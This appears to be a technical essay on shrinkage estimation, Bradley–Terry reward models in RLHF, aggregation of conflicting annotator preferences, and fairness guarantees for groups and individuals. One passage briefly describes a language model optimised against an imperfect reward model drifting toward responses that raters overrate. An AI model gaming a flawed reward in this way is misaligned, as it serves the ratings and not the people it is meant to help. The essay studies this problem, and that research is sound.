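Efron and Morris propose a compromise called limited translation, which follows the James–Stein formula but never moves an estimate more than a set distance from the player's own measurement. With the cap at 0.68 standard deviations, the highest possible risk for any player drops from 4.60 to 1.52, compared with 1 for no pooling. The method still keeps 80 percent of the reduction in overall risk from shrinkage.

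The cap raised Clemente's prediction from .290 to .351, close to the .346 he went on to hit. But it lowered Munson's from .244 to .218, and he went on to hit .316. Munson had the largest error of the 18 players under every method tested, and the cap increased that error from 1.08 to 1.49 on the converted scale, even though it guarantees a limit on the worst possible risk. This cap also raised the total error in the sample, although a slightly looser one reduced it.

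The cap helps people whose unusual measurements reflect something real about them and hurts those who were merely unlucky. A model can't distinguish between these two kinds of player from 45 at-bats alone. Efron and Morris knew from Clemente's performance in other years that he was exceptional.

Pericchi and Perez trace the Clemente problem to the combination of squared loss and a light-tailed prior. A prior is the distribution of abilities that the model assumes before it uses an individual's results. Under a normal prior, extreme ability is so improbable that the model attributes to luck the same share of every player's distance from the average. Heavy-tailed priors make extreme ability more probable. With a double exponential prior, the pull toward the average levels off for extreme measurements, much as it does under a cap. With a Cauchy prior, the pull shrinks toward zero as the measurement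 gets more extreme.

They also show that a Cauchy prior gives the same estimates as a normal prior combined with a loss that weights errors more heavily for people far from the average. So a statistician who thinks exceptional people are more common than the normal curve implies can make the same predictions as one who thinks errors about them matter more.

Replacing the normal prior with a Cauchy prior raised Clemente's prediction to .314 and reduced total squared error by 5 percent relative to James–Stein, but it moved Munson's prediction slightly further from the truth, from .245 to .238. The model with the lowest total error, 7 percent below James–Stein, predicted .291 for Clemente, almost the same as his original prediction. Its prediction for him was more uncertain, though. The 80 percent prediction intervals from all three Cauchy models included .346, while those from the other models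 did not. These are small gains on 18 players whose results statisticians have known for half a century, so they show that the approach can work but provide little evidence of how often it will.

### Does a lower total justify any one estimate?

Vassend, Sober and Fitelson, in *The Philosophical Significance of Stein's Paradox*, argue that whether to shrink estimates depends on one's goals. They imagine a Ms. Multi-Tasker, who shrinks three estimates because she wants the lowest total error. Mr. One-at-a-Timer has the same evidence but cares about each estimate for its own sake, so he keeps the plain measurements. Under the philosophers' view, which they call holistic pragmatism, neither person is making a mistake. The econometrician Aris Spanos objects that using a biased estimator means giving up from the outset on finding the true value. Vassend, Sober and Fitelson reply that no method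 can reliably find the exact value from finite data, so it is reasonable to prefer a smaller expected error.

An example from Efron and Morris shows how little the theorem implies about any single item. Suppose a statistician adds the share of foreign cars in Chicago to the 18 batting averages, and 40 percent of the cars in a sample are foreign. Shrinkage pulls that estimate down toward the group average of about 27 percent. But if the statistician had recorded the share of domestic cars instead, shrinkage would have pulled the 60 percent down too, and the two estimates would sum to less than 100 percent. Either choice lowers the expected total error over the 19 quantities, but only one moves the car estimate in the right direction. Some Bayesians reject this kind of pooling because someone who is sure that baseball and cars are unrelated has no reason to let batting averages change their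 estimate of the share of foreign cars.

An insurer might still want the lower total error. *Bayes, Oracle Bayes and Empirical Bayes* (Efron, 2019) describes a simulation with 1,500 quantities in two clusters, where knowing the overall distribution of true values cuts the average squared error by more than 40 percent. Efron points out that this reduction could be useful to an actuary planning next year's rates, even if one cluster were traffic accidents and the other flood damage. But nobody would want to mix the two when judging one particular claim.

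Shrinkage often serves both goals. Vassend and colleagues explain that if the true values are close enough together, shrinkage lowers the expected error of every individual estimate, so Mr. One-at-a-Timer should use it too. They suggest leaving anyone already known to be exceptional out of the pool. The company that runs an assistant is in Ms. Multi-Tasker's position, while each user has a stake in only one estimate. Most users would still favor pooling, since it makes their own settings more accurate. The company's conflict is with unusual users, and the same conflict arises when developers choose between one pooled language model and many personalized ones.

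Hull and Kolesár (2026), in *Shrink Responsibly*, review methods for estimating how much individual schools and teachers raise test scores, and note that New York City's public schools publish shrunken estimates to help parents choose. They recommend shrinkage for decisions that cover many schools or teachers, such as identifying the weakest, but acknowledge that it understates how far true outliers are from the average. To estimate the effect of one teacher, they advise ordinary regression without shrinkage. A published figure may be used for both purposes. Small schools usually have noisier estimates, which the standard method pulls harder toward the average, so an outstanding small school will tend to look more ordinary to parents than an equally outstanding large one.

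## Theory: learning one set of preferences from people who differ

Developers of language models can't count how much a person values one answer over another the way Efron and Morris could count a player's hits, so they infer values from choices. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of fitting a language model to people's preferences, annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers pool these comparisons to train a reward model, which scores responses, and then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses. This method averages over both the noise in each person's choices and the differences between people, but averaging handles the noise much better than the differences.

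### From choices to values

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model of choice. If a person values option A at *u*(A) and option B at *u*(B), the chance that they choose A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*u*(A) − *u*(B)))

The chance of choosing A depends only on how much its value exceeds the other option's. The chance is 50 percent when the difference is zero, 62 percent when it is 0.5, 73 percent when it is 1 and 98 percent when it is 4.

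Randomness in people's choices helps show how strongly they prefer one option to another. Someone who always picked the better option would reveal which one they preferred but not by how much. Under Bradley–Terry, the frequency of a choice depends on the size of the gap, so a person who picks A in 62 of 100 comparisons appears to value it about 0.5 more than B. This kind of random noise averages out with more data, and the standard error of that estimate falls from about 0.2 after 100 comparisons to 0.02 after 10,000.

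Developers fit one reward model to everybody by adjusting its scores until the predicted choices match the recorded ones as closely as possible. With a single pair of options, A and B, the fitted difference between their scores is the logarithm of the odds that A is chosen. If 73 percent of all choices favor A, the difference is about 1, whether all the annotators lean moderately toward A or 73 percent always choose it and 27 percent never do. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the fitted model as the utility function of a "mythical" user.

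According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), annotators' answers range from stable preferences to responses that express no preference at all. If 40 percent of answers were coin flips, a true gap of 0.5 would be measured as 0.3. The model would underestimate how strongly people prefer A but still rank it first.

### Why bias does not wash out

Suppose a user prefers short answers by 0.5, but long ones look more thorough, which adds 1 to their appeal when the user chooses. The user then picks the long answer 62 percent of the time. A developer who assumed that this user likes short answers and errs only at random would expect 38 percent long answers, and a few hundred comparisons would rule that assumption out.

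Two explanations remain. Either the user values long answers 0.5 more than short ones and chooses with some random noise, or the user values short answers 0.5 more and has a bias of 1 toward long ones. Both predict the same choices, so more comparisons of this kind cannot show which is right. Choosing the simpler explanation doesn't help either, because a preference for length is about as complex to describe as a bias toward it. People's tastes in food and music really are complicated, which is a reason not to assume that values are simple and that bias accounts for all the complexity.

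A developer who uses Bradley–Terry assumes that all errors are random, and so ends up with the first explanation. The bias enters the reward model as a preference, and more data only makes the mistaken estimate more precise.

How much this matters depends on where the mistakes are. In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, an online dialogue, one participant asks why a slightly inaccurate reward model should be catastrophic. The other replies that slight inaccuracy is fine if it is slight everywhere, but that human ratings are sometimes spectacularly far from what people want. This is a worse version of the optimizer's curse, since a language model trained to get high scores will tend to produce the responses that raters overrate.

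### How wrong can the inferred values be?

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied how slight errors in the assumed model of human behavior affect the values inferred from people's actions, such as steering a spacecraft in a video game. They usually assumed that people take better actions more often.

Their first theorem is a negative result for actions on a continuous scale. For any assumed human model, any set of recorded actions and any tolerance, however small, there is a possible person whose behavior stays within that tolerance of the model in every situation, but whose values the method gets badly wrong. The squared error is more than half of the largest squared distance between any two sets of values under consideration. The recorded actions are the ones this person was most likely to take, so unlucky data doesn't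 explain the error.

The proof works by changing the person's behavior only at the recorded actions, so someone who often steers at 30 degrees would have to be far less likely to steer at 30.1. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that real people are unlikely to behave like this.

Their second theorem rules such people out. It assumes that behavior responds smoothly to values (technically, that the probabilities of actions are strongly log-concave in the values). Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making the chocolate better never sends them back to vanilla. The theorem then says

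expected squared error in values ≤ (2/*c*) × average mismatch between modeled and actual behavior

where the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and *c* reflects how firmly the actions pin down the values. Halving the mismatch halves the bound. Hong and colleagues also assume that the data single out one set of values, and they give a simple navigation problem in which the smoothness assumption fails. In their experiments, with simulated biases and with real players, small mismatches did not produce large errors.

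So improving a human model is worthwhile even if it will never be perfect. But the bound is reassuring only when the mismatch is small, and in the example of long and short answers, the model predicts 38 percent when the true figure is 62 percent. A developer would have to know that this bias exists before correcting it.

Observing a person's choices may not be enough to tell whether that person is biased. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) consider a user who repeatedly picks among options with unknown success rates and learns from the outcomes, while an AI system sees only the picks. Suppose the user mistakes one failure in five for a success. An option that succeeds 50 percent of the time then seems to succeed 60 percent of the time, and this user behaves exactly like an unbiased user whose option succeeds 60 percent of the time. The paper proves that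 no method based on the picks alone can tell the two users apart better than guessing.

This bias preserves the ranking of options, but the system would underestimate how strongly people prefer one option to another. An option that succeeds 70 percent of the time seems to succeed 76 percent, so it still looks better than the first option, but the gap shrinks from 20 points to 16.

Confirmation bias is more harmful, because the user discounts failures of an option they already trust. Biechy and colleagues show that such a user may stay with an inferior option forever. But the system can detect this bias by intervening to make the trusted option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user will then give up on the option, while a biased user will keep choosing it. The same test can fail for a bias that does not depend on beliefs, and nobody yet knows whether passive observation could reveal confirmation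 bias. The test also deliberately gives users bad results, which would be hard to justify in medicine.

### Disagreement and the Borda count

Now suppose that everyone's choices reflect their values apart from random noise, but their values differ. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites research showing that annotators can disagree because a question is ambiguous or their values differ, not only because someone made a mistake. A pooled reward model cannot represent these sources of disagreement because it fits one score per response.

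*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that if annotators compare every pair equally often, those scores rank the options by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by its average chance of being chosen over another. This is because, at the best fit, the model predicts as many wins for each option as that option actually had. An option with a higher score has a higher predicted chance against every rival, and therefore more predicted wins, so the order of the scores has to match the order of the wins.

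Borda count can pass over the majority's favorite. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, give an example with five people choosing a color. Two of them rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Counting one win for each person who prefers the row's color to the column's gives:

| | Over red | Over blue | Over green | Total |
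|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | – | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Blue | 3 | – | 3 | 6 |
| Green | 0 | 2 | – | 2 |

Red wins, although three of the five people rank blue first. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these comparisons predicts that people choose red over blue 58 percent of the time, but only 40 percent prefer red. Without green, which is nobody's first choice, blue would win three votes to two. Adding green didn't change anyone's opinion of red or blue.

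Red is defensible because nobody ranks it last. Two people put green between red and blue, and Borda count in effect treats this as a sign that they care more about the difference between red and blue. They may, but that inference depends on which other options happen to be on the list and how often annotators see them.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) checked how often this matters, using values estimated from 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys. Changing how often each answer came up for comparison could alter the Borda ranking for 306 of the questions, and the top answer for 136. More data would not help, because the calculation already assumes an unlimited amount.

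Borda count can also favor a response that few people like much. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, one third of users want long summaries, one third want short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium ones. Long and short summaries each have an average value of 1.33, compared with 1 for medium ones. Borda count still ranks medium summaries first, because they win 50.3 percent of their comparisons.

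Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that disagreement cancels, leaving the pooled ranking the same as the ranking by average value, if people's departures from the average are independent between options and follow the same distribution for each option. The distribution must also be reasonably ordinary, such as a normal one. The proof does not cover cases where some options divide people more than others.

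### A mild majority and a strong minority

Suppose 85 out of 100 people prefer answer A by 0.5, and the other 15 prefer answer B by 4. The average difference in value is

0.85 × 0.5 − 0.15 × 4 = −0.175

so B is better on average. But the share of choices that favor A is

0.85 × 0.622 + 0.15 × 0.018 = 0.532

The pooled model sees A winning 53 percent of the time, estimates a difference of +0.13, and favors A.

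If the 15 people felt twice as strongly, the average difference would be −0.775, but A's share would fall only from 53.2 to 52.9 percent. These people already choose B 98 percent of the time, so a stronger preference would barely change their choices.

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a hypothetical case of this kind. A company trains an assistant for college applicants on its customers' feedback. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, an American aid program for low-income students. The assistant learns to mention the grants less, which slightly improves its answers for most users but seriously harms the few who need the money.

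In the 85/15 example, a model that learned the true average of −0.175 would be 0.675 too low for each of the 85 and 3.825 too high for each of the 15, and those errors average zero. The pooled model's errors average +0.30, so the harmlessness argument fails for it even at the factual step. The noise in people's choices has averaged out, but the logistic curve flattens at both ends, so averaging along it gives a different result from averaging the values themselves.

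*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) shows that when the features that distinguish responses are normally distributed, the pooled fit points in the direction of a weighted average of everyone's preferences. Each person's weight is the average, over pairs of responses, of *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is their chance of choosing the first response. The weight is largest for someone who chooses at random and close to zero for someone who is nearly certain, so people who are more certain lose influence. As a rough guide, the formula gives each of the 85 people a weight of 0.235 and each of the 15 a weight of 0.018, about 13 times less.

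Their remedy, the sign estimator, fits scores to agree with as many individual choices as possible, ignoring how lopsided the vote on each pair was. It ranks the options correctly by average value if preferences are symmetric around the average, because the majority then always prefers the option with the higher average value. Aouad and colleagues tested it on simulated personas calibrated to real people, without requiring their preferences to be symmetric. The angle between the estimated and true average preferences fell from 63° to 41°, and the share of comparisons on which the two disagreed fell from 12 to 8 percent.

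The sign estimator would not help the 15 people. Preferences in that example are as lopsided as the errors, and because 53 percent of choices favor A, the sign estimator favors A too.

Discounting strong preferences also has advantages. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whichever group has the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. And if a designer makes strong preferences count for more, some people will overstate theirs. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) constructs rules under which nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. One such rule counts each person's view on each question as a single vote, whatever its strength. Under that rule, A would win 85 to 15.

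### Are the strengths comparable?

The claim that B is better on average assumes that one unit of value means the same thing for everyone. The Bradley–Terry model does not establish this, because it measures value by how consistently someone chooses. A careful annotator with a mild preference can therefore look the same as a careless one with a strong preference.

Suppose the 15 people are twice as consistent as the other 85, and really prefer B by 2 on the scale that applies to the 85. The average difference is then 0.425 − 0.3 = +0.125, so A is the better answer after all. A is better whenever the minority's preference for B is below about 2.8 on that scale.

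Statisticians can give each annotator a separate consistency parameter. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that one number per person may be too crude, because the same annotator can be reliable on some kinds of prompts and unreliable on others. *MixDPO* (2026) finds that even methods designed for diverse preferences generally assume that everyone holds their preferences with the same strength.

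Wojtowicz and colleagues justify adding up values with a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. He proved that if a society's preferences meet certain conditions of rationality, and the society is indifferent whenever all its members are, then its preferences must be a weighted sum of theirs. The theorem does not determine the weights. Averaging with equal weights is a moral choice, and rules that protect the worst-off weigh people differently. Equal weighting also requires a common scale for measuring people's preferences.

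### How far average welfare can fall

Assuming a common scale for people's values, Gölz and colleagues measure how bad the result can be by a method's distortion. This is the best achievable average value divided by the average value the method delivers, in the worst case over all possible populations. They put values on a scale from 0 to 1 and multiply the differences between them by a number β before applying the Bradley–Terry formula, so a high β means that choices follow values closely.

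If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + *e*^−β) / (1 − *e*^−β)

when there are many options. This is about 2.5 for β = 5 and 5 for β = 10. It holds even with unlimited data, and a population much like the 85/15 example shows why. Let β be 5. Twenty percent of people value one special response at 1 and all the others at 0, while 80 percent value the special response at 0 and all the others at 0.1. The special response then wins almost exactly 50 percent of its comparisons, and so does every other response. The data look like coin tosses, and anyone picking from a long list will probably miss the special response. Its average value is 0.20, against 0.08 for the rest.

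Pooled fitting can do worse than this minimum. Gölz and colleagues show that its distortion is at most the square of the bound above, or about 6.4 for β = 5, and at least roughly β when β is large. These figures assume that training can change the language model as much as needed to maximize reward. In practice, developers keep it close to its starting point, and distortion can then grow exponentially with β. Suppose most comparisons are between A or B and a third response that the language model can hardly ever produce. The reward model will fit those comparisons at the expense of the rare ones between A and B, even though the language model chooses almost entirely between A and B.

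Another method, Nash learning from human feedback, doesn't use scores. It trains a language model whose responses are chosen at least half the time over those of any rival model within the same limits. Gölz and colleagues prove that it achieves the lowest possible distortion in all the settings they study. Maura-Rivero and colleagues show that it approximates a voting rule called maximal lotteries, which picks blue in the example with five people. The rule would still pick A in the 85/15 example, because A wins more than half of the choices.

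Distortion is a worst case over all possible populations, so a factor of 2.5 or 6.4 does not estimate what real users lose. The 12 percent disagreement among the simulated personas is probably closer to ordinary conditions, though it counts comparisons rather than measuring welfare.

### What information about annotators would repair

A second population could consist of 100 people who all prefer A by 0.13. They would choose A 53 percent of the time, just like the mixed population of 85 and 15, but for them A is better. No analysis of single, anonymous choices can tell these populations apart. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved a general version of this result for people who choose without noise. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang extended it to Bradley–Terry, and Shirali and colleagues extended it to any continuous model of choice.

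Knowing which two answers came from the same person already helps. If everyone compared A and B twice, with fresh noise each time, people in the uniform population would repeat their first answer 50 percent of the time. In the mixed population they would repeat it 60 percent of the time, because the 15 almost always repeat theirs. Shirali and colleagues use such pairs to estimate how much people disagree and to correct the pooled fit for that disagreement. The correction is an approximation that works best when preferences are not too spread out. In the 85/15 example it would move the estimate in the wrong direction, from +0.13 to about +0.16.

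If every type of user answers every question, the unanimous answers alone are enough to recover the average preference exactly. Suppose one person prefers A by 0.5 and another prefers B by 4. When they agree, the odds that they agree on A are *e*^(0.5 − 4), so the logarithm of the odds is the sum of their preferences, and half of that is their average. Shirali and colleagues tested this on the language model Llama-3-8B with three simulated types of user who wanted responses of different lengths. The reward model's agreement with the true average rose from 89.6 to 93.9 percent.

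The drawback is that the method discards every comparison on which people disagree. The paper proves that with more than three types, any method that trains the language model directly on such comparisons and reliably finds the best policy must do the same. A panel of 20 people matching the 85/15 population, 17 of one type and 3 of the other, would be unanimous on about one question in 16 million.

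They suggest it may be more practical to fit a separate reward model for each type of user and average the results. This uses all the data, but it needs enough comparisons from each type, and strong preferences are the hardest to measure. Someone who prefers B by 4 has an 83 percent chance of choosing it ten times out of ten, a result that is also consistent with a preference of 8.

Asking annotators to rank several responses can supply some of the missing information. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that pairwise choices cannot reveal the mix of preferences among annotators, and that identifying this mix requires rankings of three or more responses. A ranking contains several choices known to come from one person.

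Annotators could even stay anonymous if developers recorded how long they took to answer. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses a model from psychology in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold for one option or the other. The stronger the preference, the sooner this happens. In the 85/15 example, the 15 people would answer about twice as fast as the others, so choices of B would be noticeably faster on average. Echenique and colleagues prove that developers can recover the average preference from choices and response times together, even if each person answers only once.

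Their main proof assumes that everyone has the same threshold. This is the comparability assumption again, since a cautious person takes longer to decide without caring any less. They tested the method on synthetic data and on an experiment about choices over time. Standard datasets for training language models do not yet include response times.

If all this succeeded, the reward model would correctly rate B as better on average. Giving everyone B would leave the 85 people worse off by 0.5 each, or 42.5 in total, whereas giving everyone A would leave the 15 people worse off by 60 in total. Both losses come from giving the same answer to people who want different ones. A personalized model could avoid them if it could identify each person's group from a few choices.

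## Theory: fairness guarantees for groups and for single persons

Researchers in algorithmic fairness have proposed a series of guarantees about the errors of models that cannot be right about everybody. The guarantees are mostly for models that predict a probability, such as the chance that someone will repay a loan. The error for one person is the predicted probability minus the true one. Most of the guarantees require the errors to average roughly zero over some group of people, and they become stronger as the groups become smaller and more numerous.

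### From one average to many overlapping groups

Suppose a benefits office uses a model to predict which of 1,000 claimants will need help with a form. In fact 300 of them will: 250 of the 500 older claimants and 50 of the 500 younger ones.

The weakest guarantee is that the model is correct on average, so its predictions must average 30 percent. A model that gave each older claimant a 10 percent chance and each younger one a 50 percent chance would satisfy this guarantee, even though it reverses the two groups.

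A model is calibrated if, among the people who receive a given score, the share who have the outcome matches the score. For example, about 30 percent of the people scored at 30 percent should need help. The reversed model is not calibrated, because half of the claimants it scores at 10 percent need help. But a model that gives all 1,000 people a score of 30 percent is perfectly calibrated. Its score is 20 points too low for the older group and 20 points too high for the younger one, and the two errors cancel. If the office offers help only to people who score above 40 percent, nobody in either group gets it.

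Calibration within groups applies the same test to older and younger claimants separately. Scores of 50 percent for older claimants and 10 percent for younger ones would pass. But the same problem can recur inside a group. Suppose 200 of the 250 older claimants who live alone need help, but only 50 of the 250 who live with others do. A score of 50 percent is then 30 points too low for those living alone and 30 points too high for the rest. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, describe how a lender could discriminate in this way while remaining calibrated. The lender gives every member of a disadvantaged community the community's average chance of repaying, which hurts the members who are good risks. The lender need not intend this, since an algorithm that maximizes returns may learn more about other people because doing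 so is more profitable.

Their remedy, multicalibration, requires a model to be approximately calibrated within every group in a large collection, and the groups may overlap. The designer defines the collection by how hard the groups are to pick out, for example by including every sufficiently large group that can be described with up to four attributes. "Older and living alone" uses only two, so the score of 50 percent would fail this requirement. The algorithm looks for a group and a score level at which the predictions are off on average, corrects those predictions, and repeats until it finds no more. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that this can make any existing model multicalibrated without making it less accurate.

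The groups have to be large enough to measure. In the paper's simplest bound, the amount of data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but with the sixth power of 1/γ, where γ is the smallest group's share of the population. Halving that share multiplies the bound by 64, though the paper later improves it.

No designer can extend the guarantee to every possible group. For example, only a perfect model would be calibrated for the group of claimants who will turn out to need help. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with a forecaster who gives one city an 80 percent chance of rain on each of ten days and another city 20 percent. It rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second, so the forecasts are calibrated. The mayor of the first city complains that its two sunny days were as sunny as the other city's, yet were given a much higher chance of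 rain. But nobody could have picked out those two days in advance. The mayor wants balance, which means equal average predictions for cases with the same outcome, and except in degenerate cases no model can be both balanced and calibrated across groups.

### Similar treatment of similar people

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, propose a guarantee for pairs of people. Let *d*(*x*, *y*) measure how different two people are for the task at hand, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let *M*(*x*) be the probabilities of the possible outcomes for person *x*. A fair classifier satisfies

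*D*(*M*(*x*), *M*(*y*)) ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*)

for every pair, where *D* is the distance between the two sets of probabilities. With the simplest choice of *D*, two loan applicants who are 0.05 apart may differ by at most 5 points in their chance of approval. A fixed cutoff breaks this rule, because an applicant just above it is certain of a loan and a nearly identical applicant just below it is certain of a refusal. Lenders would therefore usually have to make some decisions at random.

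This guarantee applies to individuals, but it requires equal treatment, not accuracy. Giving everyone the same chance always satisfies it, so the model that scored all 1,000 claimants at 30 percent would pass. Applying the guarantee also requires someone to decide how similar any two people are. Dwork and colleagues call this one of the most challenging parts of their framework, and suggest that a regulator might impose a similarity measure or a civil rights organization might propose one. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) adds that no method that works from samples can guarantee the rule for every pair, and offers a weaker version that holds on average over groups of pairs.

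### Why guarantees stop short of the single person

If a model gives Alice a 30 percent chance of needing help and she does need it, that outcome is consistent with a true probability of 30 percent or 90 percent. Checking the prediction requires data on other people like her, and the result depends on who counts as like her. Half of older claimants need help, but 80 percent of those living alone do. Matching on everything the office knows about Alice leaves only Alice in the group. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing the right group the reference class problem.

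Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, show that outcomes provide little information about individual probabilities. In one possible world, every day has a 50 percent chance of rain. In another, God has picked half the days at random in advance, and rain is certain on those days and impossible on the others. Weather records from the two worlds would look the same. A constant forecast of 50 percent is exactly right every day in the first world but wrong by 50 percentage points every day in the second, where its errors average zero. *On Individual Risk* (2014) therefore evaluates forecasts against what happened, not against "true probabilities".

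This limit is less severe for preferences that people reveal many times. A developer can check a prediction of how often Alice wants a long answer against hundreds of her choices. But the developer still has to decide which of her earlier requests resemble the present one, so the reference class problem still applies, now to occasions instead of people.

A modeler could instead give each person a range. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) consider a doctor who tells a patient to expect a drug to lower their blood pressure by 10 to 15 mmHg. Split conformal prediction, one way to produce such ranges, fits a model to half of the data, measures its errors on the other half, and finds a margin large enough to cover about 95 percent of them. Adding that margin on either side of each new prediction gives ranges that contain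 the true value at least 95 percent of the time, if new patients come from the same population as the old ones.

That figure is an average over patients. If 5 percent of them are under 25, the ranges could be wrong for all of those younger patients and right for everyone else.

Earlier researchers had proved that, without assumptions about the data, a 95 percent guarantee for each exact set of characteristics is useless. When characteristics vary continuously, any method that provides this guarantee must produce ranges of infinite average length for almost every patient. The data almost never include another patient with exactly the same characteristics, so a statistician cannot rule out that a given patient responds quite differently from the others without assuming that similar patients respond similarly.

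Barber and colleagues tried a weaker requirement, 95 percent coverage in every group that makes up at least 10 percent of patients. A crude way to meet it is to use ranges that are right 99.5 percent of the time overall, because even if all the failures fell within one such group, they would affect at most 5 percent of it. But these ranges are usually extremely wide, and the paper proves that no method can do much better. Useful ranges require a narrower guarantee, such as one that applies only to groups of patients who resemble each other.

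### Mislabeled data and the lottery of mistakes

Everything so far assumes that the recorded outcomes are correct. In *Regretful Decisions Under Label Noise*, Nagaraj, Liu and colleagues (2025) study what happens to individuals when some of the records are wrong. They define an anticipated mistake as a prediction that appears wrong during training, given the record and any correction for noise. An actual mistake is a prediction that differs from the true outcome. A person's regret is 1 if one kind of mistake occurs without the other, and 0 otherwise. Regret therefore counts both wrong predictions that look right and right predictions that look wrong.

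The paper proves that expected regret equals the probability that the record is wrong. For a model trained directly on yes-or-no records, this is because only a prediction that conflicts with a wrong record is correct, and better training cannot change that.

Suppose 10 of 100 records are wrong. The model's predictions match five of them, so five mistakes look correct, and differ from the other five, so five correct predictions look like mistakes. The anticipated number of mistakes equals the true number, but total regret is 10.

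Some training methods aim for this balance by adjusting the loss so that the anticipated and true totals are equal when averaged over all the ways the noise could have fallen. Nagaraj and colleagues call this hedging and show that it amounts to making the most likely guess about whether each record is wrong. But the noise fell in only one way, as with the coin toss before a release. If each of 100 records independently has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that all these guesses are right is 0.6 percent.

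A small amount of noise can leave many people unsure whether their own result is correct. In the paper's screening example, 10 percent of patients have a disease, and 10 percent of those get a false negative. Out of 1,000 patients, 100 are ill and 10 of them get a negative result. Only 1 percent of all results are wrong, but 910 people have a negative result, and any one of them could be among the 10. The paper calls this a "lottery of mistakes" and concludes that it would undermine the value of screening. That seems too strong, because a negative result still lowers a patient's chance of having the disease from 10 percent to 1.1 percent. The paper counts people as part of the lottery in the same way whether their risk is 1 percent or 40 percent.

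Nagaraj and colleagues ran their clinical tests on five datasets of 3,456 to 62,916 patients. They treated the existing labels as correct and changed 5, 20 or 40 percent of the positive ones to negative. The table gives logistic regression results for two datasets with 40 percent of the positive labels changed. Apparent error is the error rate measured against the altered labels.

| Dataset | Training method | Apparent error | True error | Regret |
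|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | Ignores noise | 30.0% | 43.0% | 19.7% |
| Lung cancer | Hedges | 36.5% | 31.1% | 19.7% |
| Mortality | Ignores noise | 27.7% | 33.2% | 19.5% |
| Mortality | Hedges | 30.9% | 19.4% | 19.5% |

Hedging greatly reduced the true error but left regret unchanged. A hospital comparing the models on its own records would choose the worse one in both cases, because ignoring the noise gives a lower apparent error.

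Hedging changed the kind of regret. In the lung cancer data, the figures imply that ignoring the noise gave about 16 percent of patients a wrong prediction that looked right and 3 percent a right prediction that looked wrong. With hedging, these shares were about 7 and 13 percent. (The paper reports 23.4 percent instead of 16, but that cannot be a share of all patients because it exceeds the total regret.) Even when only 5 percent of positive labels were changed, more than half of the patients in every dataset had a negative label that might have been wrong.

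Although no method can say which records are wrong, some are more doubtful than others. Nagaraj and colleagues flag doubtful cases in four steps:

1. Use the assumed noise rates to draw a plausible set of wrong labels, discarding draws with an untypical number of them.
2. Reverse those labels to get a dataset that might be the correct one, and train a new model on it.
3. Repeat this many times.
4. For each person, count how often the new model's prediction conflicts with the label that it was trained on.

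People with high counts are the most likely to receive a prediction they would regret. In a dataset on shock with 20 percent of the positive labels changed, withholding predictions for the 40 percent most doubtful cases reduced the error among the rest by 6.6 percent compared with using the model's own confidence to choose which predictions to withhold. Dropping the most doubtful fifth of the training data also improved accuracy.

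The method's main limitation is that it needs the correct noise rates. In the clinical tests, the researchers knew these rates because they had added the noise themselves. Scoring a new patient with the method also requires a noisy label for that patient, such as the result of a quick test. To apply the method to preference data, a developer would have to know how often annotators or users pick the option they like less, and may not be able to work this out from the choices alone.

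### When equally accurate models disagree

Correct labels do not settle who gets misjudged. Predictive multiplicity is the existence of several models that are about equally accurate but make different predictions for the same people. Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, give an example with 100 cases, described by two yes-or-no features. An outcome is positive if exactly one of the features is present. A linear classifier cannot express that rule, so the best it can do is get 75 cases right. Four classifiers achieve this:

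| Features present | Cases | True outcome | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 25 | – | – | – | – | **+** |
| Second only | 25 | + | + | + | **–** | + |
| First only | 25 | + | + | **–** | + | + |
| Both | 25 | – | **+** | – | – | – |

The mistakes are in bold. Each model misjudges a different set of 25 cases, so if the cases are people, whoever chooses the model decides which people are misjudged.

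Marx and colleagues then examined records of American defendants from a study of COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. They compared the best linear model with all others whose error rate was at most 1 percentage point higher. Switching to one of these could change 17 percent of the predictions, and 44 percent of people would get a different prediction from at least one of them. Across eight datasets on reoffending and missed court dates, the share of people with conflicting predictions ranged from 4 to 53 percent. This share can also differ between groups. For violent rearrest, 72.9 percent of African-American defendants had conflicting predictions, compared with 37.2 percent of white defendants. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites other research in which disagreement was concentrated near decision boundaries and disproportionately affected minorities.

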